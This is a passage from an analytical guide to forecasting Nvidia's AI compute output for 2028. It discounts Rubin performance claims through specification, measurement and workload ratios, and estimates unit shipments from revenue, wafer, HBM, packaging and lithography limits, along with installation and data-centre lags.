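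A memory shortage is harder to work around, because Rubin needs HBM4 too. Across the whole tree, the memory branches remove an average of 2.5 million H100e, and most of that loss could carry over to Nvidia's total. Someone forecasting that total should therefore spend more time on HBM supply than on Kyber's midplane.

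## Discounting performance claims

The scenario tree used Nvidia's own ratings to convert packages into H100e. Those ratings also need checking, because Nvidia has described Rubin's advantage over Blackwell in several ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reported a claim of up to five times the performance in some workloads. Mujtaba listed a tenfold cut in the cost of generating text and a fourfold cut in the number of GPUs needed to train certain models. In May, NVIDIA (2026) advertised ten times the throughput for AI agents.

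All of these could be true of the same chip, since they describe different work. To get from any of them to useful performance, a forecaster needs three ratios:

specification ratio = final specification ÷ announced specification

measurement ratio = speed on a benchmark ÷ final specification

workload ratio = speed on the real mix of work ÷ speed on that benchmark

When the forecaster multiplies the ratios, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the speed on real work divided by the announced specification. This only works if the denominator of each ratio is the numerator of the previous one. Otherwise the forecaster counts a shortfall twice or misses it.

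### Rubin's changing specifications

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. In March 2025 Nvidia was aiming for 13 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each Rubin, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Nvidia later raised the target to 22 TB/s. Before the launch, Windows Report expected early shipments to reach only about 20 TB/s, because memory suppliers were struggling to meet the higher target.

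Nvidia's June 2026 documents still implied a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s for the Rubin GPU, but by October the figure was 19.2 TB/s, according to a comparison of the two versions in HardverFokusz's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026). NVLink, which connects GPUs in the same rack, also became slower.

| Date | Memory bandwidth per GPU, TB/s | NVLink per GPU, TB/s | 4-bit speed per GPU, petaflops |
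| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 13 | – | 50 |
| June 2026 | 22 | 3.6 | 50 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 50 |

A petaflop here is a million billion operations per second. The March 2025 figure of 50 petaflops is the rack's announced 3.6 exaflops divided by its 72 packages.

Nvidia hinted at the change between June and October. At the Hot Chips 2026 conference, it presented totals, reproduced by ServeTheHome, of 2 million petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 800,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth for a 100-megawatt site. At 50 petaflops per GPU, that is 40,000 GPUs with 20 TB/s each, though the totals are too heavily rounded to rule out 22 TB/s.

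The specification ratio for bandwidth is 0.87 measured from June 2026 and 1.48 measured from March 2025. The finished chip has almost 50% more bandwidth than Nvidia first announced, but someone who looked only at the October revision would conclude that Nvidia exaggerates. Forecasters should therefore compare performance claims, like dates, with past claims made equally far in advance.

Nvidia cut the specifications of the eight-GPU server, HGX Rubin NVL8, more sharply. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), which relays ServeTheHome's account, lists total memory bandwidth of 130 TB/s, down from 176 TB/s, and memory capacity of 2 TB, down from 2.3 TB. Each GPU therefore gets about 16 TB/s, compared with 19.2 TB/s for a Rubin GPU in the large rack. Using seven memory stacks per GPU instead of eight would give roughly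 these figures, but Nvidia has not said that it removed one.

According to the same account, Nvidia's final specifications kept the headline compute figures at 50 petaflops for running models and 35 for training them. The speed of the network between racks rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s per GPU. However, PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the training figures for the eight-GPU server fell by 4–7%.

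According to PCWPlus, Nvidia said that the earlier numbers were preliminary development targets and that the new ones are what the system can sustain in volume production. Nvidia did not say whether problems with HBM4 had forced the change. The explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to discount other specifications that Nvidia publishes before volume production.

Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia made the revision by quietly editing its specification sheet. Forecasters should therefore save dated copies of these pages and watch for small changes in wording. HardverFokusz noticed, for example, that the memory attached to the Vera processor went from 1.5 terabytes to "up to" 1.5 terabytes, which turns the same figure into a maximum.

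This hardly affects a forecast in H100e, because Rubin's rated arithmetic performance stayed the same. Even if a fifth of all Rubins (an invented share) went into eight-GPU servers and those GPUs' 8-bit ratings fell as much as the training figures did, the total would fall by only about 1%.

### Why measured speed is below peak

The measurement ratio is always below 1 because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In training, engineers call this ratio utilisation. It is the arithmetic the training run needed divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

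A forecaster can often calculate utilisation from published figures. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.66 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The average speed was therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.66 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

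That is 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The next table adds two of Meta's training runs. All three rows use widely cited figures from the developers, which a forecaster should check against the original reports. The last row assumes that Meta used H100s.

| Training run | Number format | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Share of peak for that format | Share of 8-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
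| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16-bit | 380–430 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Mostly 8-bit | 343 | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 8-bit | 390 | 20% | 20% |

Meta's GPUs did about the same amount of arithmetic per second for both Llama models. Their utilisation seems to have halved because Meta switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubled the peak rate against which utilisation is measured. A 40% or 80% discount from peak is therefore meaningless without the number format.

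It would also be a mistake to reduce an H100e forecast by 80% because training runs reach only a fifth of peak. The H100 falls short of its own peak too, so most of the shortfall cancels:

useful multiple = rated multiple × (new chip's utilisation ÷ H100's utilisation)

A Rubin is worth 8.4 H100e by its 8-bit rating. If both chips reach 20% of peak, the Rubin does 8.4 times as much useful work as an H100. If the Rubin reaches only 15% (an invented figure) while the H100 stays at 20%, it does 6.3 times as much.

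Some of a chip's rated speed may never be usable. In the A100's generation, Nvidia added circuits that double peak speed by skipping zeros in a fixed pattern. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used them, because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin has a new version that needs no retraining, but Nvidia has not published its effect on accuracy. H100e avoids the problem by counting only dense operations.

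### How software changes the ratio

A new chip's measured speed usually rises for a year or more after launch, as engineers rewrite the software that runs on it. This shows up in a chip's scores across successive rounds of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit timed runs of standard tasks. Nvidia reported that software alone had raised some of the H100's scores by up to 54% within about six months of the chip's first results in 2022.

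Newer evidence comes from an early test of Rubin by CoreWeave, a cloud company. Ibarra and colleagues compare Rubin's cost per token with that of the GB200, the main Blackwell system, first with the GB200 running 2025 software and then with it running July 2026 software. The hardware is the same in both comparisons, so dividing Rubin's first advantage by its second gives the GB200's gain from a year of better software, which is shown in the last column.

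| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's advantage over GB200, 2025 software | Advantage over GB200, July 2026 software | Implied software gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 100 | A little over 2× | About 1.5× | About 1.4× |
| 150 | Nearly 8× | Between 1.5× and 3× | 2.7× to 5.3× |
| 200 | 5× | 3× | About 1.7× |

These gains are approximate. CoreWeave supplied the 2025 results and SemiAnalysis the later ones, so some of the difference may come from how each company ran its tests.

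Suppose a forecaster tests a chip at launch, finds that it reaches half of its expected speed, and applies a 50% discount from then on. Once software improvements make the chip 1.4× as fast as at launch, the correct discount is 30%, and at 1.7× it is 15%. A fixed discount becomes too pessimistic within a year, so the forecaster should estimate a new one for each age of the chip.

The same data show how Nvidia concluded that Rubin delivers ten times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell. Its chart compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software, at 150 tokens per second. Compared with the GB300, the improved Blackwell system, running July 2026 software, Rubin's throughput per megawatt is about twice as high at up to 100 tokens per second and about four times as high at 200.

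Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two chips at the same age can be fair, because Rubin's software will improve too. But someone choosing what to buy in 2026 needs to compare the chips on the same date, and someone forecasting 2028 compute needs to compare them at the ages they will have reached by then.

Most Rubin chips will run fairly mature software in 2028 because they can reuse Blackwell's low-level programs, called kernels. Engineers had to write new kernels when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell, and Feynman will again need many new ones. If Feynman first ships in late November 2028, the median estimate, almost none of its work that year will run on mature software.

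### From one benchmark to the real mix

CoreWeave's test used DeepSeek R1, an older model, and gave it single requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Much real use no longer resembles this test. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, now account for most of the traffic from models in commercial use. According to a report that NVIDIA cites, one agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

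Artificial Analysis explains, in describing its agentic benchmark, that an agent's session can grow past 100,000 tokens while each reply is only a few hundred tokens long. The system has to keep the earlier text in memory and return to it at every step, so memory size and speed matter more than in a short chat. *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026) reports that MLPerf added agentic tests too, in its September 2026 round.

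The choice of test can change the result by more than a factor of two. In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, Nvidia said the GB300 delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. Nvidia also reported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on Artificial Analysis's agentic benchmark. Both are the seller's best-case figures for nearly the same two generations of hardware.

Memory alone can make a large difference to performance. The GB300 has nearly the same 8-bit rating as the GB200 but 50% more memory. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300's throughput on one large model was up to 2.83 times the GB200's, because the extra memory allowed an arrangement of the work that did not fit on the GB200.

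A new chip can also do work that its predecessor can't. In CoreWeave's test, Rubin could serve users at 350 tokens per second, which neither Blackwell system could do. At 300 tokens per second, Rubin's advantage per megawatt over the GB300 jumped to 5.4 times, mainly because the GB300 was at its limit. Multiples measured at such high speeds describe a new service, so a forecaster should leave them out of an average for existing work.

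To average the rest, the forecaster needs to know how the older chip divides its time:

speedup on the mix = 1 ÷ sum of (share of old chip's time ÷ speedup on that work)

For example, Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour and owning a GB200 costs $1.84. Multiplying Rubin's advantage in cost per token by the ratio of these hourly costs gives its advantage in throughput per GPU, which is about 2.9 at ordinary speeds and 5.8 at 200 tokens per second. If a GB200 spends half its time on each kind of work, Rubin's overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2.9 + 0.5 ÷ 5.8), or 3.9. The simple average of 4.4 is too high because Rubin spends more of its time on the work it speeds up least.

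A single average performance figure may not be enough for buyers. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark, designed by researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London, that reports cost, speed and accuracy separately because "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". A forecaster of total capacity has to use an average, but should state the mix of workloads behind it.

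### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

One alternative is to replace H100e with a unit that better reflects the work chips do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November 2026. Inference means running a trained model. The index compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic.

These features matter because a model produces text one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's active parameters and the stored text of the session from memory. When a chip serves only a few users at once, it finishes the arithmetic quickly and then waits for data from memory, so faster arithmetic adds almost no speed.

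Memory size affects how many chips a model needs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format. They fit on six Rubins with 288 gigabytes each. They would need eight packages with 192 gigabytes each, the memory size of the smallest version of Rubin Ultra that Nvidia has reportedly tested. The difference in memory would not change the H100e rating of each package.

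Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales data. The resulting growth rates, 4.6× for agentic inference and 2.6× for 8-bit compute, imply that the average unit of H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic work. October's bandwidth cut could reduce the performance of a rack of Rubins by at most 13%, even if the rack depended entirely on memory speed. A forecaster who applied exactly the right discount for that cut could still misjudge agentic capacity by much more than 13% by measuring it in H100e. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give this kind of gap as the reason for creating the index.

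If the average unit became 1.8 times as useful every year, an H100e shipped in 2028 would do about three times as much agentic work as one shipped in 2026. But one year of data is weak support for that rate, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

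Rubin fits that longer trend. After the October revision, it has 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra but about 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. For work limited purely by memory bandwidth, an H100e of Rubin is therefore worth about 30% less than an H100e of Blackwell Ultra. Faster links between chips could make up some of the difference. The index could keep growing faster than H100e, but a forecaster shouldn't assume it will.

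The running example therefore stays in H100e, and the forecaster can convert the result into useful work in a separate step, with its own uncertainty range.

### From a claimed multiple to a range

Suppose the forecaster wants to know how much inference work a Rubin will do in 2028 compared with a GB200 running July 2026 software. The forecaster starts with Nvidia's claimed multiple of five. The ratios below are illustrative, but most are based on the measurements above.

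| Step | Median | 90% range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification ratio | 1.00 | None | Nvidia has published the final arithmetic speed |
| Measurement ratio at launch | 0.58 | Within a factor of 1.25 | Early tests gave 2.9× at ordinary speeds, not 5× |
| Software gain by 2028 | 1.3 | Within a factor of 1.3 | The GB200 gained about 1.4× to 1.7× at most speeds, but Rubin starts with Blackwell's kernels |
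| Workload ratio | 1.2 | Within a factor of 1.6 | Fast services and large models favour Rubin; work limited by bandwidth does not |

The software gain has its own row because it changes the measurement ratio over time. The workload ratio ranges from about 0.75 to 1.9. At the low end, Rubin's performance advantage would be slightly smaller than its 2.4-fold bandwidth advantage. At the high end, most work would resemble the fast services on which Rubin already had a 5.8-fold advantage.

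The median is 5 × 1.00 × 0.58 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 4.5. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the factor ranges combine as

ln(total factor) = √(sum of ln(each factor)²)

which gives a factor of about 1.8. The 90% range therefore runs from 2.5 to 8.1 times a GB200. Nvidia's claim of five is near the middle of that range, even though the chip reached only 58% of it in early tests at ordinary speeds.

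A shortfall can be counted twice here in several ways. According to Nvidia, outside benchmarks published before the revision already used the production configuration. If so, the measured 2.9 already reflects the slower memory, and multiplying by 0.87 to account for it would wrongly lower the median from 4.5 to 3.9. CoreWeave used an engineering sample, as Ibarra and colleagues point out, so its memory may have run faster than the final product's. The range for the measurement ratio is wide enough to cover that possibility.

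Multiplying by a typical training utilisation of 20% would be far worse, because it would reduce the ratio from 4.5 to 0.9 and imply that a Rubin is slower than the chip it replaces. Combining the workload ratio with the growth in Epoch AI's index would count the importance of memory twice, since both already allow for it.

About two-thirds of the uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale, comes from the workload ratio. If the forecaster knew the 2028 mix of work exactly, the range would narrow to 3.2 to 6.4, with the same median. More precise information about Rubin's specifications would hardly narrow it.

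The main forecast, in H100e, should use only the specification ratio. A Rubin stays at 8.4 H100e and a two-die Rubin Ultra at 8.8, which already reflects the reported loss of two dies. Nvidia could still change Rubin Ultra's rating before launch, and Rubin is only one precedent for an arithmetic rating staying the same, so an illustrative 90% range for Rubin Ultra is a factor of 1.1 either way.

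## Estimating how many chips will be made and switched on

Nvidia publishes performance ratings years ahead, but it seldom says how many chips it plans to sell or how many it sold in past quarters. A forecast of units therefore has to start from estimates of past sales.

### Counting past shipments from revenue

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's past shipments by dividing revenue by price:

units = compute revenue × product's share of that revenue ÷ average price

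Nvidia reports its compute revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue between products mainly using executives' comments on earnings calls, and takes prices from press and analyst reports. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a GPU in a GB200 system, that revenue corresponds to between 262,000 and 333,000 packages.

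Price is the least reliable input, because Nvidia sells GPUs individually, in servers and in racks. SemiAnalysis's estimates for a GB200 rack work out to $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that money counts as networking revenue and part goes to the companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI started with a range of $35,000 to $40,000 and widened it based on judgement.

Huang said that three million Blackwell packages had shipped outside China through October 2025, and he put Hopper shipments at four million. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than Huang's count, and 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% more. Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, since Huang counted six million dies and the model implies 5.1 million.

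The model may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add roughly 210,000 Blackwells to the estimate, which closes a little under half of the gap. Lower prices could explain the rest. If the model's Blackwell revenue is right, three million packages sold for about $33,000 each on average, not the $39,000 the model assumes.

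The two errors partly cancel. The model's total is 2% below Huang's in chip count and about 7% below in H100e, since each missing Blackwell counts as about 2.5 Hoppers. A forecaster can therefore trust the total more than the split between generations.

The same arithmetic can be used to check other people's figures. Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. At an illustrative $60,000 to $80,000 per package, that is 250,000 to 330,000 packages. To reach Nomura's reduced forecast of 1.63 million Rubins for 2026, Nvidia would then have to sell about 1.3 million more by the end of December, which would account for nearly all of its expected revenue for those weeks. Nomura was probably counting chips made rather than chips sold, or dies rather than packages.

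### Counting chips from their components

Revenue shows what Nvidia has sold, but a forecaster can start from the supply of parts to estimate what it could sell in 2028. Epoch AI's second method links chips to processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

It estimates the number of processor wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by a price per wafer. Process names such as "3 nm" are labels for successive generations.

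| Process | Median price per wafer | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000 to $19,000 |

TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At the median price, that is about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Epoch AI then divides the wafer count by TSMC's share of world capacity, which it estimates at 85% to 95%.

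TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates. For memory, it uses the market's total value, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

The other half of the method works out how much of each part a chip needs:

processor wafers = units ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

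memory = units × gigabytes per unit ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because when a package fails, its dies and memory are usually lost too. Die yields on advanced processes are typically 50% to 85%, so a forecaster who left them out could overestimate output by up to a factor of two.

A chip's parts are also made weeks before the chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. On that assumption, chips sold in 2028 use packaging capacity from roughly November 2027 to October 2028. If capacity grows by 30% a year, using capacity from January to December 2028 instead would overstate output by about 4%. The lag for processor dies is less clear, and Epoch AI's write-ups use 10, 12 and 16 weeks.

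Epoch AI gets its ranges by drawing the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times and reporting the middle 90% of the results. In about 5% of the draws, according to its FAQ, the four largest chip designers used more memory in 2025 than the world produced, so some inputs in those draws must be wrong. The annual totals are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend on guesses about when Nvidia built up its inventory.

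The best outside check comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Dividing that write-off by Epoch AI's estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. Epoch AI's packaging figures also agree with several analysts', but that is weaker evidence because analysts may share sources.

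### Which part limits production

Epoch AI found that packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest chip designers used 98% to 99% of the supply. Their share fell to about 85% later in 2025 as TSMC expanded packaging capacity. Memory then became the scarcest input, and by the last quarter the four designers were using 97% of it. They used only about 10% of advanced processor wafers that year, so AI companies could still outbid phone makers for more.

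In 2026, most new accelerators moved to TSMC's 3 nm family, called N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) identifies N3 wafers as one of the biggest limits on supply, with memory next and packaging easing. It forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly because it first has to build more factory space.

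Phones are the main remaining source of N3 wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that giving AI a quarter of the wafers meant for phones in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubins to be made. That is roughly 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which is low, probably because each Rubin rack also needs N3 wafers for its Vera processors and network switches.

Other sources consider memory the main limit. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the constraint has moved from packaging to the allocation of HBM. The International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Higher prices may not end the shortage soon, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable as HBM. According to Chiam and colleagues, each bit of HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four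 with HBM4.

The two views are compatible because wafer and memory supply are both close to their limits, and a small change in either could decide which one limits production. It also depends on the chip. A shortage of N3 wafers limits Rubin but not Blackwell, which uses an older process, while a shortage of memory-making capacity can affect both.

Packaging is probably the loosest of the three constraints, but estimates of its capacity differ widely. Even for the end of 2026, less than a month away, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month and TechSoda gives 120,000 to 140,000.

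### Why output falls below the median limit

Suppose a forecaster estimates that wafers, packaging and memory would each allow 100 units of output, with a 90% range within a factor of 1.3. It is tempting to forecast 100 units. But a chip needs all three parts, so production follows whichever is scarcest:

output = smallest of (wafer limit, packaging limit, memory limit)

Each limit has a 50% chance of being above 100. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are above 100 is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so output will probably be below 100. The median output is about 88, the level that all three limits together have a 50% chance of exceeding. Each limit alone has a 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, chance of exceeding it.

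The range also becomes lopsided. A single limit runs from 77 to 130, while the smallest of three runs from 71 to 106, because a shortfall in any part cuts output and extra supply of one part hardly helps when supply of the other two is ordinary.

| Limits | Median output |
| --- | --- |
| One | 100 |
| Two, independent | 92 |
| Three, independent | 88 |
| Three, with a correlation of 0.5 | 91 |
| Three, with a correlation of 0.8 | 94 |
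| Three, independent, two of them with medians of 130 | 98 |

Correlation reduces the effect because when limits rise and fall together, it is less likely that at least one will be unexpectedly low. Some correlation is likely here. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans packaging around its wafer supply, since packaging capacity without processors would be wasted. But the same planning keeps the limits close together, and the table's last row shows that the effect nearly disappears only when one limit is clearly the lowest.

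Companies also respond to shortages. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add capacity for substrates, the boards that packages sit on. Nvidia has also used another company, Amkor, to package some H200s. If the three limits were 80, 100 and 110, and suppliers closed half the gap between the lowest two, output would rise from 80 to 90.

How much they can respond depends on the time available. A packaging line takes less time to add than a wafer factory, which takes two to three years to build, according to Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. A factory that TSMC starts in December 2026 will therefore add little or nothing to 2028 shipments, and the factories that matter for that year are already under way. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Could 10X Its Sales. One Bottleneck Is Stopping It* (2026) lists TSMC's N3 schedule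 as Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half and Japan in 2028. A forecaster should discount these announced dates like any others.

### The ceiling set by lithography machines

Production of wafers for the most advanced chips depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, whose supply is slower to expand. These machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

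Patel estimates that producing a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year requires about 3.5 EUV machines. The chips take about 55,000 N3 wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. Other processor wafers and memory bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year.

Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV lithography machines are already installed and expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

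Lithography will still be far from limiting Nvidia's output in 2028. Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt Rubin site imply 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so 8 million Rubins would amount to 20 gigawatts, and making them would take 70 lithography machines. By Patel's numbers, about 425 will be installed by the start of 2028. Phones, PCs and other companies' accelerators also need these machines, but a forecaster of Nvidia's 2028 output can ignore lithography and focus on wafers and memory.

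The supply of ASML's lithography machines matters more for later years, and Patel expects it to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Supply could also grow faster than he expects. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* reports that ASML plans capacity for about 85 machines in 2027 and is studying a further 30% increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110, a level Patel did not expect until around 2030.

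### From shipped to running

The running example counts chips when Nvidia ships them, so a forecast of working compute has to add an installation lag. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this lag at about one quarter, with a range of half a quarter to two quarters.

There is little direct evidence for those numbers. CoreWeave said it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But many GB200 racks waited for months in early 2025 because of overheating. Lags can therefore lengthen across the industry when a new rack design arrives, which is a reason to use a longer lag for Kyber than for another version of the existing rack.

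The formula for a delay to all supply also gives the share of chips that are running. If the stock grows at 2.5× a year and the lag is the same for every chip, 89% of chips are running with a lag of half a quarter, 80% with one quarter and 63% with two. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 74% of its own chips running at the end of 2025, with a range from 62% to 91%.

Assuming the same lag for every chip can give a wrong estimate of how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year to be switched on and the rest start almost at once. If the stock of chips grows 2.5× a year, 60% of it would be running. Applying the median lag of one year to every chip would give only 40%.

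If chips start work one quarter after they ship, those Nvidia ships from October to December 2028 will start work in 2029. They account for 34% of the compute shipped in 2028 if shipments grow 2.5× a year, as calculated earlier, or about 28% at an illustrative 1.3×. Chips shipped in late 2027 would start work in 2028 and partly offset this delay.

### Delays and changes at data centres

Unfinished data centers can also delay chip installation. Epoch AI tracks large sites and publishes a log of changes, *AI data centers updates* (2026). The log's categories are power, compute, cost and chip counts. It has no category for planned opening dates, which would be needed to build a useful distribution of delays like the one for chip launches.

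Between 19 October and 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its projection of a site's eventual compute three times:

| Site | Earlier projection, H100e | Later projection, H100e | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Horinger | 168,000 | 141,000 | −16% |
| Huawei Wuhu | 222,000 | 151,000 | −32% |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,669,000 | 2,251,000 | −39% |

Three revisions are too few to estimate a distribution, and they don't show that the sites are shrinking. Epoch AI changed its estimate of which chips the two Huawei sites would hold, but their projected power changed by less than 2%. At Cedar Rapids, Epoch AI replaced some of the Rubins in its projection with B300s, so projected compute fell even though the listed number of chips rose. A forecaster who cut every site's projected compute by 30% on this evidence would be treating corrected chip estimates as failures to build.

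The log shows that capacity arrives in large steps. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, for example, went from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e in one update. If a step like that slips by a few weeks, most of a site's compute can move into the next year. To measure such delays, a forecaster could save Epoch AI's projected timelines now and compare them with later entries.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, show how to put this uncertainty into a model. They estimate the electricity use of AI data centres in 2030 from documented expansion plans. For each site, they multiply its planned power by the share they expect to be completed, by how far it has ramped up and by factors for its load and cooling. The ramp is

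share of full load = (years since opening + 1) ÷ ramp duration, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to open a 1,000-megawatt site in 2028 but completes only 70% of it, and fills that part in equal steps over three years. The site runs at 233 megawatts in 2028, 467 in 2029 and 700 in 2030. If the opening slips to 2029, the site runs at zero megawatts in 2028.

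Xie and colleagues draw completion shares, opening years, ramp durations and other inputs 5,000 times. They project 2030 emissions of 68.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under current policies, with a 90% range of 60.8 to 73.9 million. They hold emissions per unit of electricity fixed, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about the data centres themselves.

The method is a good model for compute forecasts, but the range looks too narrow for 2030, possibly because errors at separate sites cancel. The 2030 projection includes 391 sites. If they were equally large and each independently off by 50%, their total would be off by only about 2.5%. But a shortage of gas turbines or grid connections would delay many sites at once, and those errors would not cancel.

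The IEA describes shared bottlenecks in grid connections, turbines and chips, and warns that some planned projects will never be built. Satellite tracking shows that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US data-centre projects with their own gas power. The agency therefore considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but thinks growth could be faster afterwards.

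Power shortages affect Nvidia's shipments only indirectly. Customers may keep buying chips they can't yet install, to secure their place in the queue, but Epoch AI points out that they can't do so forever. By 2028, a long backlog of uninstalled chips would be a reason to lower the shipment forecast too.

### A range for Nvidia's units in 2028

The running example depends on how many packages Nvidia will ship in 2028, across all generations. The table estimates how many packages each part would allow. The inputs are illustrative, but each starts from a published figure.

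| Limit | Calculation | Packages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers | 2.4 million N3 wafers × 86% for AI × 55% for Nvidia × 7 packages per wafer | 7.9 million |
| Memory | 5 billion gigabytes × 55% for Nvidia ÷ 288 gigabytes per package | 9.5 million |
| Packaging | 1 million CoWoS wafers × 10 packages per wafer | 10 million |

The wafer total is 50% above TSMC's rate in late 2025, to allow for the company's new factories. Seven packages per wafer is between the 6.4 implied by Chiam and colleagues and the 7.3 implied by Patel's wafers per gigawatt. The memory total is slightly above the 2026 demand of 4.3 billion gigabytes implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures. The packaging figure extends a forecast by the bank KeyBanc, reported in *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*, that Nvidia will get 840,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027.

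If the three limits are independent and each has a 90% range within a factor of 1.5, the smallest has a median of 7.2 million packages and a range of 5.1 to 9.7 million.

Revenue gives a second estimate. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and Blackwood reports guidance of nearly $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter. If revenue has grown smoothly over the past year, fiscal 2027 will end at about $420 billion. If it then grows by 75%, in line with management's outlook, fiscal 2028 revenue would be roughly $740 billion, including about $550 billion from compute hardware. At an illustrative average price of $65,000, Nvidia would sell 8.5 million packages in calendar 2027.

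The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, falling from 10 million packages at $55,000 each to 6.9 million at $80,000. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so some of the growth in revenue may come from higher prices instead of more chips. Nomura's forecast of 75,000 NVL72 racks for 2027 amounts to only 5.4 million packages, so either Nvidia will sell many chips outside those racks or the revenue estimate is too high.

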